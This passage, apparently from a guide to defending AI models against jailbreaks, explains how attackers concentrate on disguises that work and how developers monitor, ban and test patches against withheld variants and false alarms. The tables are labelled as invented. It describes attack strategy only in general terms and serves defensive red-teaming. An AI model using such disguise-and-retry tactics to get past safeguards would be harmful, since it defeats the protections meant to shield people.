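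Success may also be concentrated in a few approaches. Suppose there are 20 ways to disguise a request. One works 20% of the time and the others never do, so the average is still 1%. An attacker who picks one disguise at random and tries it 100 times has only about a 5% chance of succeeding at all. An attacker who tries every disguise five times has a 67% chance. This attacker also learns from the first success which disguise works, and can then expect later attempts to succeed 20% of the time, rather than the 1% they would if every disguise worked equally well.

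Developers can use monitoring to respond to that success as well as to failures. If a developer detects it and blocks the disguise the same day, most of what the attacker learned becomes useless. Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of bans separately, because constant bans would waste testers' time. In the main test, they tell testers when the system would have banned them and add a time penalty. A second team works out how long the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks.

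### Checking the fix against variants and false alarms

A developer can make any reported prompt fail by blocking only that prompt or by blocking nearly everything. A useful check therefore needs both variants of the prompt the developer has not trained on and harmless requests that resemble the attack. The table shows invented results for two possible fixes to the same jailbreak.

| Test | Before | Fix A | Fix B |
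|---|---|---|---|
| Reported prompt succeeds | 90% | 0% | 1% |
| Withheld variants succeed | 85% | 60% | 4% |
| Unrelated jailbreaks succeed | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Similar harmless requests blocked | 3% | 3% | 9% |

Fix A has barely affected the method, though it looks perfect if the developer reruns only the reported prompt. Fix B has stopped most of the method but causes three times as many false alarms. For a severe jailbreak, the developer might reasonably deploy B at once and then work on the false alarms. For a minor one, waiting for a more precise fix might be better.

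Where possible, each variant should change only one thing, such as the wording, the forbidden task, the language or the length of the conversation. If only the translated versions still work, the developer knows what to repair. Clymer and colleagues suggest that when jailbreaks are rare, the developer can learn more by making several edited versions of each one a tester finds, giving each version to a different tester and seeing how well daily patching handles them all.

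By the 3/n bound, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a success to support a claim that a fix blocks over 99% of attempts. Those attempts should cover many variants, since testing one prompt 300 times provides little evidence about whether the fix blocks other variants.

Measuring false alarms requires a large sample of ordinary traffic as well as the difficult harmless cases. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a new classifier raises the share of harmful requests it catches from 90% to 99% and the share of harmless ones it wrongly blocks from 0.5% to 0.7%. For every million requests, it stops about one more harmful request and blocks about 2,000 more harmless ones. That may be a good trade if the harmful request could help someone build a weapon, and a bad one if the answer is available elsewhere.

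Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring the user's request separately from the model's answer, so that refusing a legitimate request counts as a failure. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, and tests whether refusals hold under common attacks. An index like this can show a general shift in the model's behavior after a fix, but it can't replace testing the fix against variants of the jailbreak it was meant to block.

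Developers should run the same tests when they relax a safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes retraining a classifier to allow more harmless biology, then checking that it would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. Besides testing plain harmful requests, developers should rerun every jailbreak that the stricter classifier stopped, along with its variants, because the relaxed classifier may block a plain request but miss a disguised one.
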